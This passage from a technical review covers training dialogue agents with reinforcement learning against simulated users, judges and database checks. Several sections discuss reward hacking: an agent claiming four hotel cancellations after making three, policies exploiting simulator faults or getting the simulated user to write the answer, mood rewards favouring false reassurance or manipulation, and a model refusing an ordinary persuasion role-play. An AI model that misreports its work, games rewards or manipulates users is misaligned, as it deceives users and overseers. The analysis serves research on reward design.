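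In the published examples, GPT-3.5 answers a beginner's question about behavioural cloning with a numbered questionnaire. The trained policy asks whether the person has heard of machine learning, and then whether they have used a computer or smartphone. This manner is clearly better, but the researchers compared the policy with only one 2023 model, using one prompt. Asking that model for short replies and one question at a time might have removed much of the difference.

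The researchers also ran a larger test of the travel task with 50 simulated customers, again played by GPT-3.5. Each customer had a personality and one activity they would enjoy. An agent succeeded if it recommended that activity within 15 utterances, counting both speakers.

| Measure | Prompted GPT-3.5 | Trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right activity at any point | 82% | 86% |
| Right activity on the first recommendation | 18% | 44% |
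| Average tokens per utterance | 118 | 43 |

The difference in final success is two customers out of 50. Hong and colleagues explain that the task was easy for both agents because the simulated customers knew exactly what they wanted and often said so plainly. The gap in first recommendations is 13 customers, or nearly three standard errors, and is unlikely to be chance. But GPT-3.5 tended to offer a spread of activities, which this measure penalises. The trained policy also had an advantage because the model that wrote its training data also played the customers.

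Neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. In the imagined dialogues printed in the paper, the agents already speak in short turns and ask one question at a time, so a GPT-2 model that only imitated them might also have beaten prompted GPT-3.5.

The researchers did compare the policy with cloning, but only in situations they chose for their difficulty. They looked for kinds of behaviour that were poorly represented in the data, wrote three conversation openings per task to match, and played the human side themselves. In the teaching task, the user overestimates their own knowledge and then can't follow the explanation. In the travel task, the user dislikes the agent's recommendation. The 12 participants read the resulting conversations and rated them:

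| Criterion | Teaching: cloning | Teaching: filtered cloning | Teaching: RL | Travel: cloning | Travel: filtered cloning | Travel: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplished the task | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Realistic and natural | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Asked useful questions | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Overall satisfaction | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

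When a student says they did not understand an explanation of offline reinforcement learning, the filtered clone rephrases it. The policy trained with reinforcement learning asks whether the student knows the difference between online and offline learning in other fields, and builds on the answer. When a traveller worries about the cost, the reinforcement learning policy offers something cheaper, while the filtered clone only promises to keep the budget in mind.

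These examples fit the stitching hypothesis, and the gaps are large, but the ratings cover only three openings per task, and more raters would not make those openings more representative. The policy was not given a corresponding test on ordinary conversations, so we can't tell from these results how often its advantage would matter in use. In the travel task, its questions were rated about the same as the clone's (2.6 and 2.5), although the method was mainly meant to produce better questions.

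### What happens when the outcome is chosen in advance

The imagination engine sets whether a conversation will succeed or fail before GPT-3.5 generates it. The following derivation of how this affects the learned values is original to this report.

Suppose that 20% of the generator's dialogues would succeed if nobody specified an outcome. The odds of success are then 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Requesting successes half the time raises the odds to 1. Let h be everything said so far in a dialogue, including the agent's latest reply. By Bayes' rule,

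odds(success | h) = [P(h | success) / P(h | failure)] × odds(success)

If the requested successes resemble the generator's natural successes, and the requested failures its natural failures, the term in brackets stays the same. Only the last factor changes, from 1/4 to 1, so the odds of success after any reply are four times too high. A reply with a true success rate of 40% (odds of 2/3) appears to succeed 73% of the time (odds of 8/3), and one with a true rate of 10% (odds of 1/9) appears to succeed 31% of the time (odds of 4/9).

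The ranking stays the same because both odds are multiplied by the same number, and higher odds always mean a higher probability. A learner that compares the two replies by their success rates in the data still picks the better one, though it overestimates how well that reply will do.

But those rates apply when the agent carries on as it did in the data. Q-learning estimates how well a reply would do if the agent played the rest of the conversation as well as possible, and in those estimates the preset outcome can reverse the ranking.

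Suppose 100 natural conversations open with a question about budget. In 50, the customer leaves. In the other 50, the customer answers. The agent proposes something affordable and succeeds in 25 of these, and ignores the answer and fails in the other 25. An agent that always used the answer would succeed 50 times. If opening with a guess succeeds 45 times out of 100, asking and then using the answer is the better plan.

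In the generated data, each success counts four times as much as each failure. Conversations that open with a question now have weights of 50 for customers who leave, 100 for successes and 25 for ignored answers, so customers appear to answer 71% of the time (125 out of 175). Guesses have weights of 180 for success and 55 for failure, so they appear to succeed 77% of the time. A learner that plans to use every answer will therefore expect to succeed 71% of the time by asking, and will prefer to guess.

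The user's replies cause the distortion. The model writes them to lead to the chosen ending, so cooperative replies are too common in the data, and the excess varies with the opening. The guess benefits fully from this excess because its success depends only on luck with the customer, while the question benefits less because the agents in the data wasted half the answers.

If the natural success rate were known, giving the successes less weight would correct this. A more direct solution is to write the user's turns without deciding the outcome in advance, then score the dialogue.

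### Results from hindsight regeneration

The hindsight method scores dialogues afterwards. Hong, Lin and colleagues used ILQL to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the original human dialogues plus the regenerated ones. They also trained policies on dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch. In addition, they tested policies that imitated the best quarter of dialogues from each of two sources.

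For the charity task, 15 people talked to the agents and could keep any part of $2 they did not donate. GPT-3.5 also simulated 400 potential donors per method. In the counselling task, the reward was how much the strength of a person's negative emotion fell on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Donation from people | Donation from simulated users | Drop in negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted with a list of strategies | $0.51 | $0.40 | not tested |
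| GPT-3.5, prompted to reason step by step | not reported | not reported | 1.2 |
| Imitation of the best human dialogues | $0.31 | $0.42 | 1.1 |
| RL on dialogues written from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 | 1.1 |
| Imitation of the best dialogues after regeneration | $0.35 | $0.51 | 1.4 |
| RL on regenerated dialogues | $0.57 | $0.85 | 1.7 |

Regeneration beats writing from scratch by 21 cents with simulated donors but by only 5 cents with people, where the standard deviations are 75 and 62 cents. Even with 45 conversations per agent, the most that 15 people could provide at three each, a difference this small could easily be chance. Hong, Lin and colleagues suggest that the simulated gap is larger because half the simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical, a larger share than among the participants. GPT-3.5 may also be easier to persuade than a person who gets to keep the money.

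The study compares reinforcement learning with imitation on the same regenerated data in ordinary conversations, a comparison that was missing in 2023. Reinforcement learning raised 22 cents more than imitation did from people and 34 cents more from simulated donors. The result with people favors reinforcement learning but is still uncertain.

The counselling results favour regeneration more clearly. People rated the policy trained with regeneration 4.2 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.7 for the policy trained on dialogues written from scratch, which sympathised but seldom suggested anything the person could do. Both policies scored 3.5 for comfort.

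### Guiding a larger model with a small value function

GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA were small even at the time, and the companies behind the largest models did not let outside researchers retrain them this way. *Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) left the large model unchanged and trained only a small network to guide it.

The agent, GPT-4, writes a *thought* before each reply, such as a plan to mention the charity's achievements. The network takes numerical summaries of the conversation s, the thought and a possible later state g, and estimates Q(s, thought, g), the likelihood of reaching g. During training, g is picked at random from later states in the same dialogue, and the reward is 1 when the conversation reaches it. Training uses the losses of implicit Q-learning, the method behind ILQL. Two hidden layers are enough because the network doesn't have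 to produce language.

During a conversation, a language model proposes two good and two bad outcomes of GPT-4's thought, and the network estimates how likely each is. In one example, a donor has called donations a waste of money and GPT-4 plans to describe the charity's accomplishments. The network gives a probability of 0.11 that the donor becomes intrigued and 0.58 that the donor remains unconvinced. GPT-4 then decides to offer financial reports and outside endorsements instead.

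The researchers trained the network for the charity task on 2,500 dialogues between a prompted GPT-3.5 agent and simulated donors, in which the average donation was $0.21. Across 100 test conversations with simulated sceptics, GPT-4 with the network raised $0.87 on average. Without the network, GPT-4 raised $0.54 when it reasoned before each reply and $0.78 when it searched through 30 simulated continuations, which took much more compute. A GPT-2 policy fine-tuned offline on the same dialogues raised $0.31, but GPT-2 is a much smaller model than GPT-4, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method.

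The advantage over GPT-4 alone is more informative, because both agents use the same model. It disappeared when the network gave a single estimate of success instead of a separate estimate for each outcome ($0.53). But no experiment gave GPT-4 the list of outcomes without probabilities, or with random ones, so the reminder of what might go wrong could account for some of the improvement. The method was also not tested with people on this task.

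*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) also avoids relying on a single number. Its value function predicts several observed user behaviours separately, which makes the estimates easier to interpret.

### Weighting synthetic dialogues in 2026

More imagined data does not always help. Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, using Twenty Questions and the car-dealer task from LMRL-Gym, and an online shopping task. They took the first two steps of each logged conversation and had a language model write the rest, playing both sides. They then trained policies on the logged and synthetic conversations together. They call the logged conversations "real", although language models produced those too.

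With ILQL, adding the synthetic conversations lowered the score in five of seven settings. (The paper's text gives the number as four, but its results show five.) Some of the drops are within the margin of error. The score fell from 35.3 to 33.0 in the car-dealer task with the larger dataset, and from 2.60 to 2.04 in Twenty Questions.

Their remedy, BOOST, learns a weight for every conversation. An inner loop trains the policy on the weighted data, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to improve the policy's performance on a small set of held-out logged conversations. On the smaller datasets, BOOST scored best in all eight settings. With a simpler learner that regresses Q directly on the rewards that followed, the Twenty Questions score rose from 1.01 to 3.46.

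Synthetic data explain only part of the improvement. Weighting the logged conversations alone gave 2.90. Both weighting methods also trained on the held-out conversations, which covered the same object categories as the final test, while the unweighted policies had no examples from those categories. Comparing the two weighting methods with each other is therefore a fairer way to measure the effect of synthetic data. Adding synthetic conversations helped in every setting with little data, but in only three of the six settings with more data.

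Selecting conversations by apparent quality was unreliable. In the car-dealer task with little data, the regression learner scored 31.1 with all the synthetic conversations, 20.1 with only those labelled successful, and 19.9 with only those selected by Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model. But in Twenty Questions, keeping only the successes doubled the score. Selection may have hurt in the car-dealer task because a value learner needs examples of bad moves failing. GPT-2 wrote the synthetic conversations for both tasks, and a stronger model might have produced more useful ones.

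BOOST tended to give more weight to synthetic conversations that resembled the logged ones, though the correlation was weak in two of the three tasks. This weighting is a sensible way to avoid errors, but it limits how much the synthetic conversations can add about users and strategies missing from the log.

*IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to clarify what a user wants before a long research task. The agent first learns offline from 371 synthetic dialogues containing 2,347 turns. It then trains against a live simulated user, because the fixed dialogues cannot cover all the questions it might learn to ask.

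## Training a policy in live conversation with a simulated user

Online training against a simulated user repeatedly runs a batch of conversations with the current policy, scores them, and updates the policy before the next batch.

### One training step

In *MUA-RL*, researchers at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained customer-service agents in this way. The tasks came from TAU-Bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer makes a request, such as changing an order or a flight. The agent has to carry it out with tools that read and change a database, while following the store's or airline's rules.

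Each training step begins with 32 tasks. Each task has a hidden user state (here, the customer's request and details) that is included in the simulator's prompt but not the policy's. No benchmark supplies such states for open-ended chat, so Suh and colleagues took conversations from WildChat, a collection of real people's chats with OpenAI models, and had a language model summarise what each user wanted.

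The simulator writes the first message. The policy can call several tools in a row and read the results before it replies to the customer, and the simulator then answers. The conversation ends at a turn limit, which is 30 in *MUA-RL*, or earlier if the simulator outputs an agreed end marker. Suh and colleagues stop after five exchanges, and 91% of the conversations in WildChat fit within that limit.

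In MUA-RL, the reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. Suh and colleagues instead use the average score from two judges, which are given the user's intent although the policy is not.

The policy holds eight conversations for each task, all with the same customer, and GRPO compares their rewards. When the rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the conversations succeed, the advantages are

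success: √((1 − p)/p)  failure: −√(p/(1 − p))

If two of the eight succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight succeed or all fail, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that task in that step.

The update applies only to tokens that the policy wrote. Given its first message, a conversation with hidden user state z has probability

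P(conversation | z) = product over turns of π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, z)

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the π terms depend on the policy's parameters, so the terms for the user's turns and the tool results drop out of the gradient, the direction in which training moves those parameters. The software masks those tokens when it computes the loss, because otherwise a successful conversation would also train the policy to write the user's turns.

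### Starting from imitation

GRPO gets little training signal if the policy almost never succeeds. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured a 3.6% success rate on TAU-Bench tasks for a 4-billion-parameter model before any training of this kind. At that rate, all eight conversations in a group would fail about 74% of the time if every task were equally hard.

Both groups therefore begin with a *cold start*, a short phase of imitation on synthetic dialogues. Qian and colleagues used 1,000 dialogues from each of five environments, with GPT-4o playing both sides. Without them, their models stopped improving early. MUA-RL used about 2,000 dialogues, and its results for a model with 32 billion parameters separate the two stages (percentages):

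| Test | Original model | Cold start only | RL only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU2-Bench, retail | 50.2 | 58.2 | 61.6 | 67.3 |
| TAU2-Bench, airline | 23.5 | 31.1 | 41.0 | 45.4 |
| TAU2-Bench, telecom | 24.8 | 19.3 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| BFCL-V3, multi-turn tool calls | 19.6 | 26.0 | 19.3 | 28.4 |

The large gains are in retail and airline, the two domains used in training, and may overstate what the policy learned. TAU2-Bench revises the benchmark that supplied the training tasks, with changed tools and rules. Training used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and the total matches the 165 original tasks that Qian and colleagues reserve for testing. MUA-RL therefore seems to have trained on the original test tasks, which may closely resemble the revised ones.

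The telecom tasks are a better test of general skill because the domain was new to the policy, and the full method gained only 3.5 points on them. On BFCL, most of the improvement came from imitation.

The researchers also simplified the training reward by dropping TAU-Bench's requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items are in stock, because it interfered with learning the tool calls. A policy could then earn full reward without answering the customer's question.

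### The simulator's prompt and how it fails

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) includes the full prompt for a simulated user who wants help writing a document. At every turn, the simulator receives the chat so far and a finished article representing what the user wants. The simulator's instructions are to make vague requests at first, show limited knowledge, mention preferences and make occasional mistakes. Before each reply, it writes down the assistant's current solution and what it thinks is missing. It sends a fixed end marker when the simulated user is satisfied or the assistant appears unable to help.

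The simulated user's prompt forbids copying from the article because the reward depends partly on how closely the final document matches it. If the user pasted the article into the chat, the policy could score well by copying it. Stating every requirement in the first message would also undermine the task, since the policy would have nothing left to ask.

Qian and colleagues prevent leaks more strictly in an environment where the policy has to uncover the details missing from a vague request. One call to a language model generates the user's reply without access to the list of missing details. A separate call is given the list and identifies which details the policy's question covered. The first call can't leak the list, but it also has no fixed preferences to work from, so the answers it makes up during the conversation may be inconsistent.

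A simulator can also stop following a constraint. For example, a simulated traveller with a $100 limit might accept a $300 tour late in a long conversation. If the reward depends on acceptance, the policy learns to ignore the budget. If a program instead checks the sale against the hidden budget, it penalises the policy for a sale the user approved. Repeating the goal to the simulator at every turn, as Wu and colleagues do, makes such lapses less likely.

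The simulator can also fail by acting as the assistant. Instruction-tuned models are trained to help, so a simulated user may respond to a clarifying question by writing the essay or code itself. The policy could then earn reward by getting the simulated user to do the work. Wu and colleagues' prompt includes the line "You are NOT an assistant", and Qian and colleagues instruct their simulator not to offer solutions.

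The stopping rule matters for a similar reason. If the simulated user leaves too soon, the conversation may end before a good question has helped, which favours quick guesses. A user who never leaves fills the remaining turns with pleasantries that the developer pays to generate.

Some prompts add a persona to vary the users' behaviour. In one version of their simulator, Suh and colleagues draw a persona at random from a pool, such as an impatient user who wants short answers. But realistic variation can conflict with the reward. Wu and colleagues suggest that the simulated user might type the year 2099 instead of 2009. A policy that uses that year will produce a document further from the target.

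These prompts show which failures the designers anticipated, but they are not evidence of how often the simulators still fail.

### Credit for turns and conversations in UserRL

Basic GRPO gives every turn of a conversation the same credit. Qian and colleagues tested whether it helps to vary the credit by turn. They built eight environments, or "gyms", with tasks such as booking travel, persuading a user, solving a riddle and guessing what the user is thinking of. The policy can talk to the user, search for information or submit an answer, though not every gym offers all three. It earns a reward whenever it makes progress, so one conversation has a series of rewards r₁, r₂, … r_T.

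Every token in turn t receives the advantage

Aₜ = (r̃ₜ − μ) / (σ + η)

where r̃ₜ is the credit assigned to that turn, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole-conversation scores in the group, and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This leaves two choices: how to score a conversation and how to credit its turns.

A conversation's score can be the plain sum of its rewards or the discounted return, which gives earlier rewards more weight. If two conversations each earn a single point, one in the second turn and the other in the eighth, their plain sums are equal, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 their discounted scores are 0.90 and 0.48.

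The simplest way to credit turns is to give each one only its own reward. Training collapsed under this scheme because most turns receive no reward, even questions that narrow down the answer. The researchers also tried crediting each turn with discounted later rewards, rescaling rewards so that a zero becomes 0.5, and crediting all turns equally.

The published formula is ambiguous in the equal case. If every conversation received the same constant credit, all conversations in a group would have the same advantage, and the policy could not learn which ones went well. Qian and colleagues describe the scheme as mirroring GRPO, so each turn presumably receives its own conversation's score.

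Equal credit with discounted scores worked best, averaging 0.565 across the eight gyms for a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.508 for equal credit with plain sums. The more elaborate turn-level schemes scored 0.534 and 0.554 with discounted scores. The benefit came from preferring early success, and giving turns different amounts of credit added nothing.

The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.293 to 0.527, a gain that includes the effect of the cold start. Most of the gain came in the five gyms used for training, such as the travel gym, where the score rose from 0.14 to 0.51. Among the three held-out gyms, the trained model guessed five more of 41 objects in one, answered one more of 125 search questions in another, and improved slightly in the third, which tests intent discovery. GPT-4o played the user in these tests and Qwen3-32B did so in training, so the gains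 are not specific to one simulator.

### Simulating what follows a reply

CollabLLM estimates the value of a reply by continuing the conversation from it. Wu and colleagues define the *multiturn-aware reward* of reply m as

MR(m | history, goal) = E[R(history, m, future | goal)]

E averages over possible futures of the conversation, and R scores the resulting conversation for task success, interactivity and length. To estimate this average, the researchers simulate three continuations of each candidate reply, with at most two further exchanges each, and average their scores. The policy then learns to prefer replies with higher estimates. One version uses proximal policy optimization, and another uses direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies.

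In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply supplies a program that also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, which the user did not request. Another asks about these choices first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program, and both replies scored zero on immediate correctness. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the question because the simulated user's answer led to a correct program.

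The researchers compared a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters to the same model prompted to ask questions:

| Measure | Prompted to ask questions | Trained, online preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Document's similarity to the target (BLEU) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass the tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity in document writing, out of 100 | 62 | 92 |

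Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance, but the starting scores were low, and the absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. Interactivity improved much more, though the training reward included a judge's rating of it. A comparison on the document task is better evidence for the method, because the same kinds of reward worked less well without simulated future turns. In a trial with 201 people, participants were also more satisfied with the trained model.

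On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also failed to answer 28% of clear questions directly, up from 10%, so part of what it learned was simply to ask more often.

### Comparing two futures in REFUEL

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, also branch conversations, but they build the comparison into the policy update. In their method, REFUEL, the policy talks with the simulated user, then returns to a random turn, writes a second reply and continues from there. The two conversations share the same opening, and a reward model scores each as a whole.

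The update starts from a rule much like the one used in offline value learning:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp(ηQ(s, a))

Here η sets the size of the update. Taking logarithms for two replies a and a′ and subtracting removes the unknown constant of proportionality:

(1/η) · [ln(π_new(a | s)/π_old(a | s)) − ln(π_new(a′ | s)/π_old(a′ | s))] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

The Q values are unknown, but the reward of a conversation continued from a reply is an unbiased estimate of that reply's Q value. REFUEL therefore trains the policy by least squares to make the left side match the difference between the two rewards. Like GRPO, it doesn't need a separate value network.

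In the travel example, without discounting, asking about budget is worth 1 and guessing is worth 1/3. A single pair of conversations shows a difference of 1 if the guess fails, or 0 if it succeeds. Over many pairs, the least-squares estimate approaches the average difference of 2/3. With η = 1, this difference multiplies the odds of asking rather than guessing by e^(2/3), or about 1.9.

Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in conversation with a 70-billion-parameter Llama that simulated the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's replies with the original model's in 500 conversations. After two rounds of training, the trained model won 56.6% of comparisons, averaged over five turns. A model trained with the best alternative method, which used only the last reply of each conversation for training, won 54.2%.

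They also point out that the small trained model overtook the 70-billion-parameter Llama in longer conversations. On the first turn, the larger model won 70.4% of comparisons with the original model, and the small one won 55.2%. By the fifth turn, the small model led by 58.6% to 55.4%, but this lead is uncertain because, with 500 conversations, each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points. All these conversations used the same simulator as the training.

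### What the simulated conversations cost

The methods simulate very different amounts of conversation for each comparison:

| Method | Simulated user in training | Conversations compared | Limit on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MUA-RL* | GPT-4o | 8 per task | 30 turns |
| UserRL | Qwen3-32B | 8 per task | 16 turns |
| CollabLLM | GPT-4o-mini | 3 per candidate reply | 2 further exchanges |
| REFUEL | Llama-3.1-70B | 2 per shared opening | 5 exchanges |

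One batch in UserRL contains 128 tasks with eight conversations per task, or 1,024 conversations. At up to 16 turns each, a batch can reach 16,384 turns, although some are searches or submitted answers that need no reply from the user. MUA-RL has only 165 tasks, but it goes through them 25 times with eight conversations per task, for a total of 33,000.

Branching takes fewer simulated user turns per comparison. CollabLLM needs at most six to score a candidate reply. REFUEL picks a random conversation length from 1 to 5 turns and branches at a random turn within it. The first message comes from a dataset, so a pair of conversations needs three simulated user turns on average.

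The size of the simulator also matters. In UserRL and REFUEL, the simulator had four to nine times as many parameters as the policy. MUA-RL used GPT-4o, which runs on its provider's servers, so the researchers could query but not modify it. Qian and colleagues used an openly available model for all their main experiments because they considered stronger simulators too expensive.

These simulators are *frozen*, meaning that their parameters stay the same while the policy learns. This keeps the environment stable and avoids training a second model, but a tactic that exploits a fault in the simulator will keep working.

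Developers can reduce the number of simulated turns by starting from stored conversations. One of Suh and colleagues' simulators uses a real person's opening message and simulates only what follows. Developers can also branch from later turns, but the stored replies then come from another assistant, so the policy practises in situations it might never have created itself.

To test the effect of this mismatch, Gao and colleagues applied the same kind of regression to conversations that branched from stored openings instead of the policy's own. The resulting policy did better than REFUEL on the first turn (58.3% compared with 55.2%) but worse on the fifth (54.6% compared with 58.6%). One would expect this if the stored openings became less like the policy's own conversations as they grew longer, though the differences are small for a sample of 500 conversations.

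### What company laboratories have disclosed

Several companies have published research on this kind of training. UserRL came from Salesforce, and Microsoft researchers worked on CollabLLM with colleagues at Stanford. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system from Meta's Superintelligence Labs. The researchers first train models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to play users, then freeze these models and use them to train an agent.

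Phan and colleagues' simulator writes a private thought before each user turn. In an additional training method, a coach turns this thought and the user's next message into brief advice about the agent's previous reply. The agent's own model then recalculates the probability of each token in that reply with the advice in its context. Training moves the agent towards these revised probabilities, so it gets feedback on individual tokens as well as a reward for the whole task. After training, the agent sees only the public conversation. Phan and colleagues report that coaching improved results with all nine simulated users in their tests.

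Salesforce's paper includes simulator prompts and reward rules, and Meituan's gives the exact version of GPT-4o, the number of rollouts, and the turn limit. But the experiments used research models, so they do not show whether the companies train their commercial assistants the same way.

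## Where the reward comes from

Training can remove only the faults that lower the reward, so it matters who or what does the scoring. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel four hotel bookings, and the agent cancels three but reports that all four are gone. A simulated user who believes the report will be satisfied, and a judge that reads only the conversation may believe it too. A program that compares the booking database with the intended result will find the fourth booking. If the agent instead cancels all four but scolds the traveller for changing plans, the program will give full reward, while the simulated user's mood will drop.

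Developers mostly take the reward from the simulated user's verdict, the score of a judge with access to the user's hidden goal, or a mechanical check of the result. A newer method adds feedback drawn from the simulator's private reasoning.

### The simulated user's mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to comfort people, using a simulated user's emotional state as the reward. Each simulated user has a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the language model playing the user works out how this person would feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and writes the next message to match the new mood. The conversation ends when the user's emotional goal is met, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. The reward is the last score divided by 100.

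Only the last score counts, so a conversation with scores of 40, 20 and 80 gets the same reward, 0.8, as one with scores of 40, 60 and 80. The policy is not penalized for upsetting the user partway through if the final score is just as high.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available 7-billion-parameter model, on 500 scenarios. The best version was trained with proximal policy optimization and wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Its score on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to GPT-4o's 79.9. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%.

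The benchmark uses the same kind of emotion score as the training reward, and by default DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. The near-tie with GPT-4o was specific to emotional support. In a second test, which applied the same scoring to everyday chat, the model improved from 37.8 to 62.1 without having trained on such conversations. This was well short of GPT-4o's 80.9, and 30% of the model's conversations still ended below 10.

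Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in mood through explicit reasoning about the persona, the conversation and the user's goals. A developer can read that reasoning but can't check it against an independent fact, as one can with the answer to a sum. The researchers also report that the scores correlate with an established psychological questionnaire on relationships. This is some evidence that the scores measure empathy in ordinary models, but not that they remain accurate for a policy trained to raise them.

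A mood score can reflect tone, timing and whether a reply addressed what this particular person wanted, but it is poor at detecting falsehood. If a friend is anxious about a medical test, an unfounded promise that the result will be fine may raise the score more than an honest "I don't know". The model was prompted during training to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. At worst, a reward for approval can teach a policy to manipulate people.

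This kind of reward also fails if the model simulating the user refuses the role. In PersuadeGym, one of the UserRL environments, the agent earns reward by changing the simulated user's stance on a statement. Phan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 refused to play this user on all 672 turns they examined. Each time, the environment substituted a stock reply, left the stance unchanged and gave zero reward, however well the agent had argued.

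### Rewarding what the agent learns about the user

A verdict at the end of a conversation says little about which question helped. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) adds a reward for finding out about the hidden user state. It adapts *potential-based shaping*, a technique that assigns a number Φ to each state and pays the agent for increases in it. Here the relevant state is the agent's belief b about the user. In its standard form, the bonus at turn t is

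Fₜ = γΦ(bₜ₊₁) − Φ(bₜ)

In the travel example, let Φ be the probability that the agent assigns to the customer's true budget. A question that reveals the budget raises Φ from 1/3 to 1. With γ = 0.9, the agent gets a bonus of 0.9 − 0.33 = 0.57 immediately, without waiting for a sale. Asking whether the customer is looking forward to the trip leaves Φ at 1/3, so the bonus is 0.30 − 0.33 = −0.03.

The bonuses largely cancel when added up over a conversation of T turns:

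F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹Fᵀ₋₁ = γᵀΦ(bᵀ) − Φ(b₀)

If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the total bonus is −Φ(b₀), whatever the agent does. The bonus then speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. If the final potential is not zero, the agent is also rewarded for ending the conversation well informed, even if it never uses the information.

A later method gives up this cancellation. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) defines the reward for each turn as

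rₜ = outcome reward + λ · max(change in belief, 0) + efficiency term

where the belief is the agent's confidence in the correct answer and λ sets the size of the bonus. Cutting the change off at zero means that an agent isn't punished for a temporary loss of confidence. But if its confidence goes from 0.3 to 0.6, back to 0.3 and up to 0.6 again, the bonus is 0.6λ for a net gain of only 0.3. A policy could profit from becoming confused and recovering, unless the efficiency term makes the extra turns too expensive.

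Rewarding an agent for getting information from the user doesn't always help. Phan and colleagues tested InfoPO, which gives a turn extra credit according to how much the user's reply changes what the agent is likely to do next, whether or not the change is an improvement. Averaged over nine simulated users in testing, an agent trained with InfoPO scored 26.7, compared with 29.5 for one trained on the same simulator using GRPO without this credit.

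### A judge that knows the goal

A judge scores the finished conversation and doesn't have to stay in character as the user. Suh and colleagues gave their judges the user's intent but withheld it from the policy. This helps when, for example, a traveller never mentions a $100 limit and the agent recommends a $300 tour. The recommendation looks sensible in the transcript, and the conversation may look better than one that used a turn to ask a question. A judge given the limit can mark it down. A judge without that information could in principle allow for the uncertainty and score the guess 1/3, but only if it identified budget as relevant and had information about how budgets vary among customers.

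A grader that knows the goal also tends to reward lucky guesses. If the customer's budget is low, an agent that immediately proposes a cheap tour fully meets the goal in fewer turns than an agent that first asks about the budget. GRPO compares conversations with the same hidden user, so in this group guessing earns a reward of 1 and asking earns 0.9. Groups with richer customers favour asking, but they only offset this bias if the training set contains enough of them. If more than 90% of the simulated customers have low budgets, always proposing the cheap tour earns the highest average reward. A mechanical check against the hidden goal has the same weakness.

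The goal itself may be wrong. For example, Suh and colleagues give their judges intent summaries, and if a summary contains a mistake, the judges score the policy against that mistake.

Another risk comes from combining several criteria into one number. Phan and colleagues used a judge with access to a scenario's facts and rules to train their simulated users. It scored how clearly the user showed an assigned behaviour (e), whether the timing was right (p), naturalness (n) and consistency with the task (c):

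reward = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

With each score between 0 and 1, a simulated user that completely contradicts the scenario can still earn a total of 0.9. The researchers acknowledge that a simulated user can violate individual constraints and still get a high total. A judge that scores agents would have the same problem if it gave little weight to whether the agent completed the task.

Judges are also noisy, and averaging the scores of several judges reduces the noise less when their errors are correlated. If two judges have errors of equal size with correlation ρ, averaging their scores multiplies the typical error by √((1 + ρ)/2). This factor is 0.71 for independent judges but 0.95 if the correlation is 0.8, which is plausible for language models with similar training. Averaging also does not remove a preference that both judges share, and their preferences may differ from those of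 real users.

Finally, a judge that is given the goal may still be unable to tell whether the agent achieved it. In the hotel example, the traveller wanted four cancellations and the transcript says the agent made four, but that doesn't prove it did. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) raises the objection that agents trained with judges may learn to produce convincing conversations without reliably bringing about the right result.

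### Comparing two databases

LOGIGEN replaces the judge with a comparison between the final state of a database and a target state. Three language-model agents build each task. One of them, the Architect, writes the rules of a business, such as a company travel desk where flights over $1,000 need a manager's approval. It then turns the rules into database triggers, small programs that run whenever someone tries to change a record. If a change breaks a rule, the database rejects it and returns an explanation.

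The *Set Designer* fills the database with records close to the limits. For example, if a rule allows N bookings, a customer may start with N − 1, so the agent soon has to deal with the rule.

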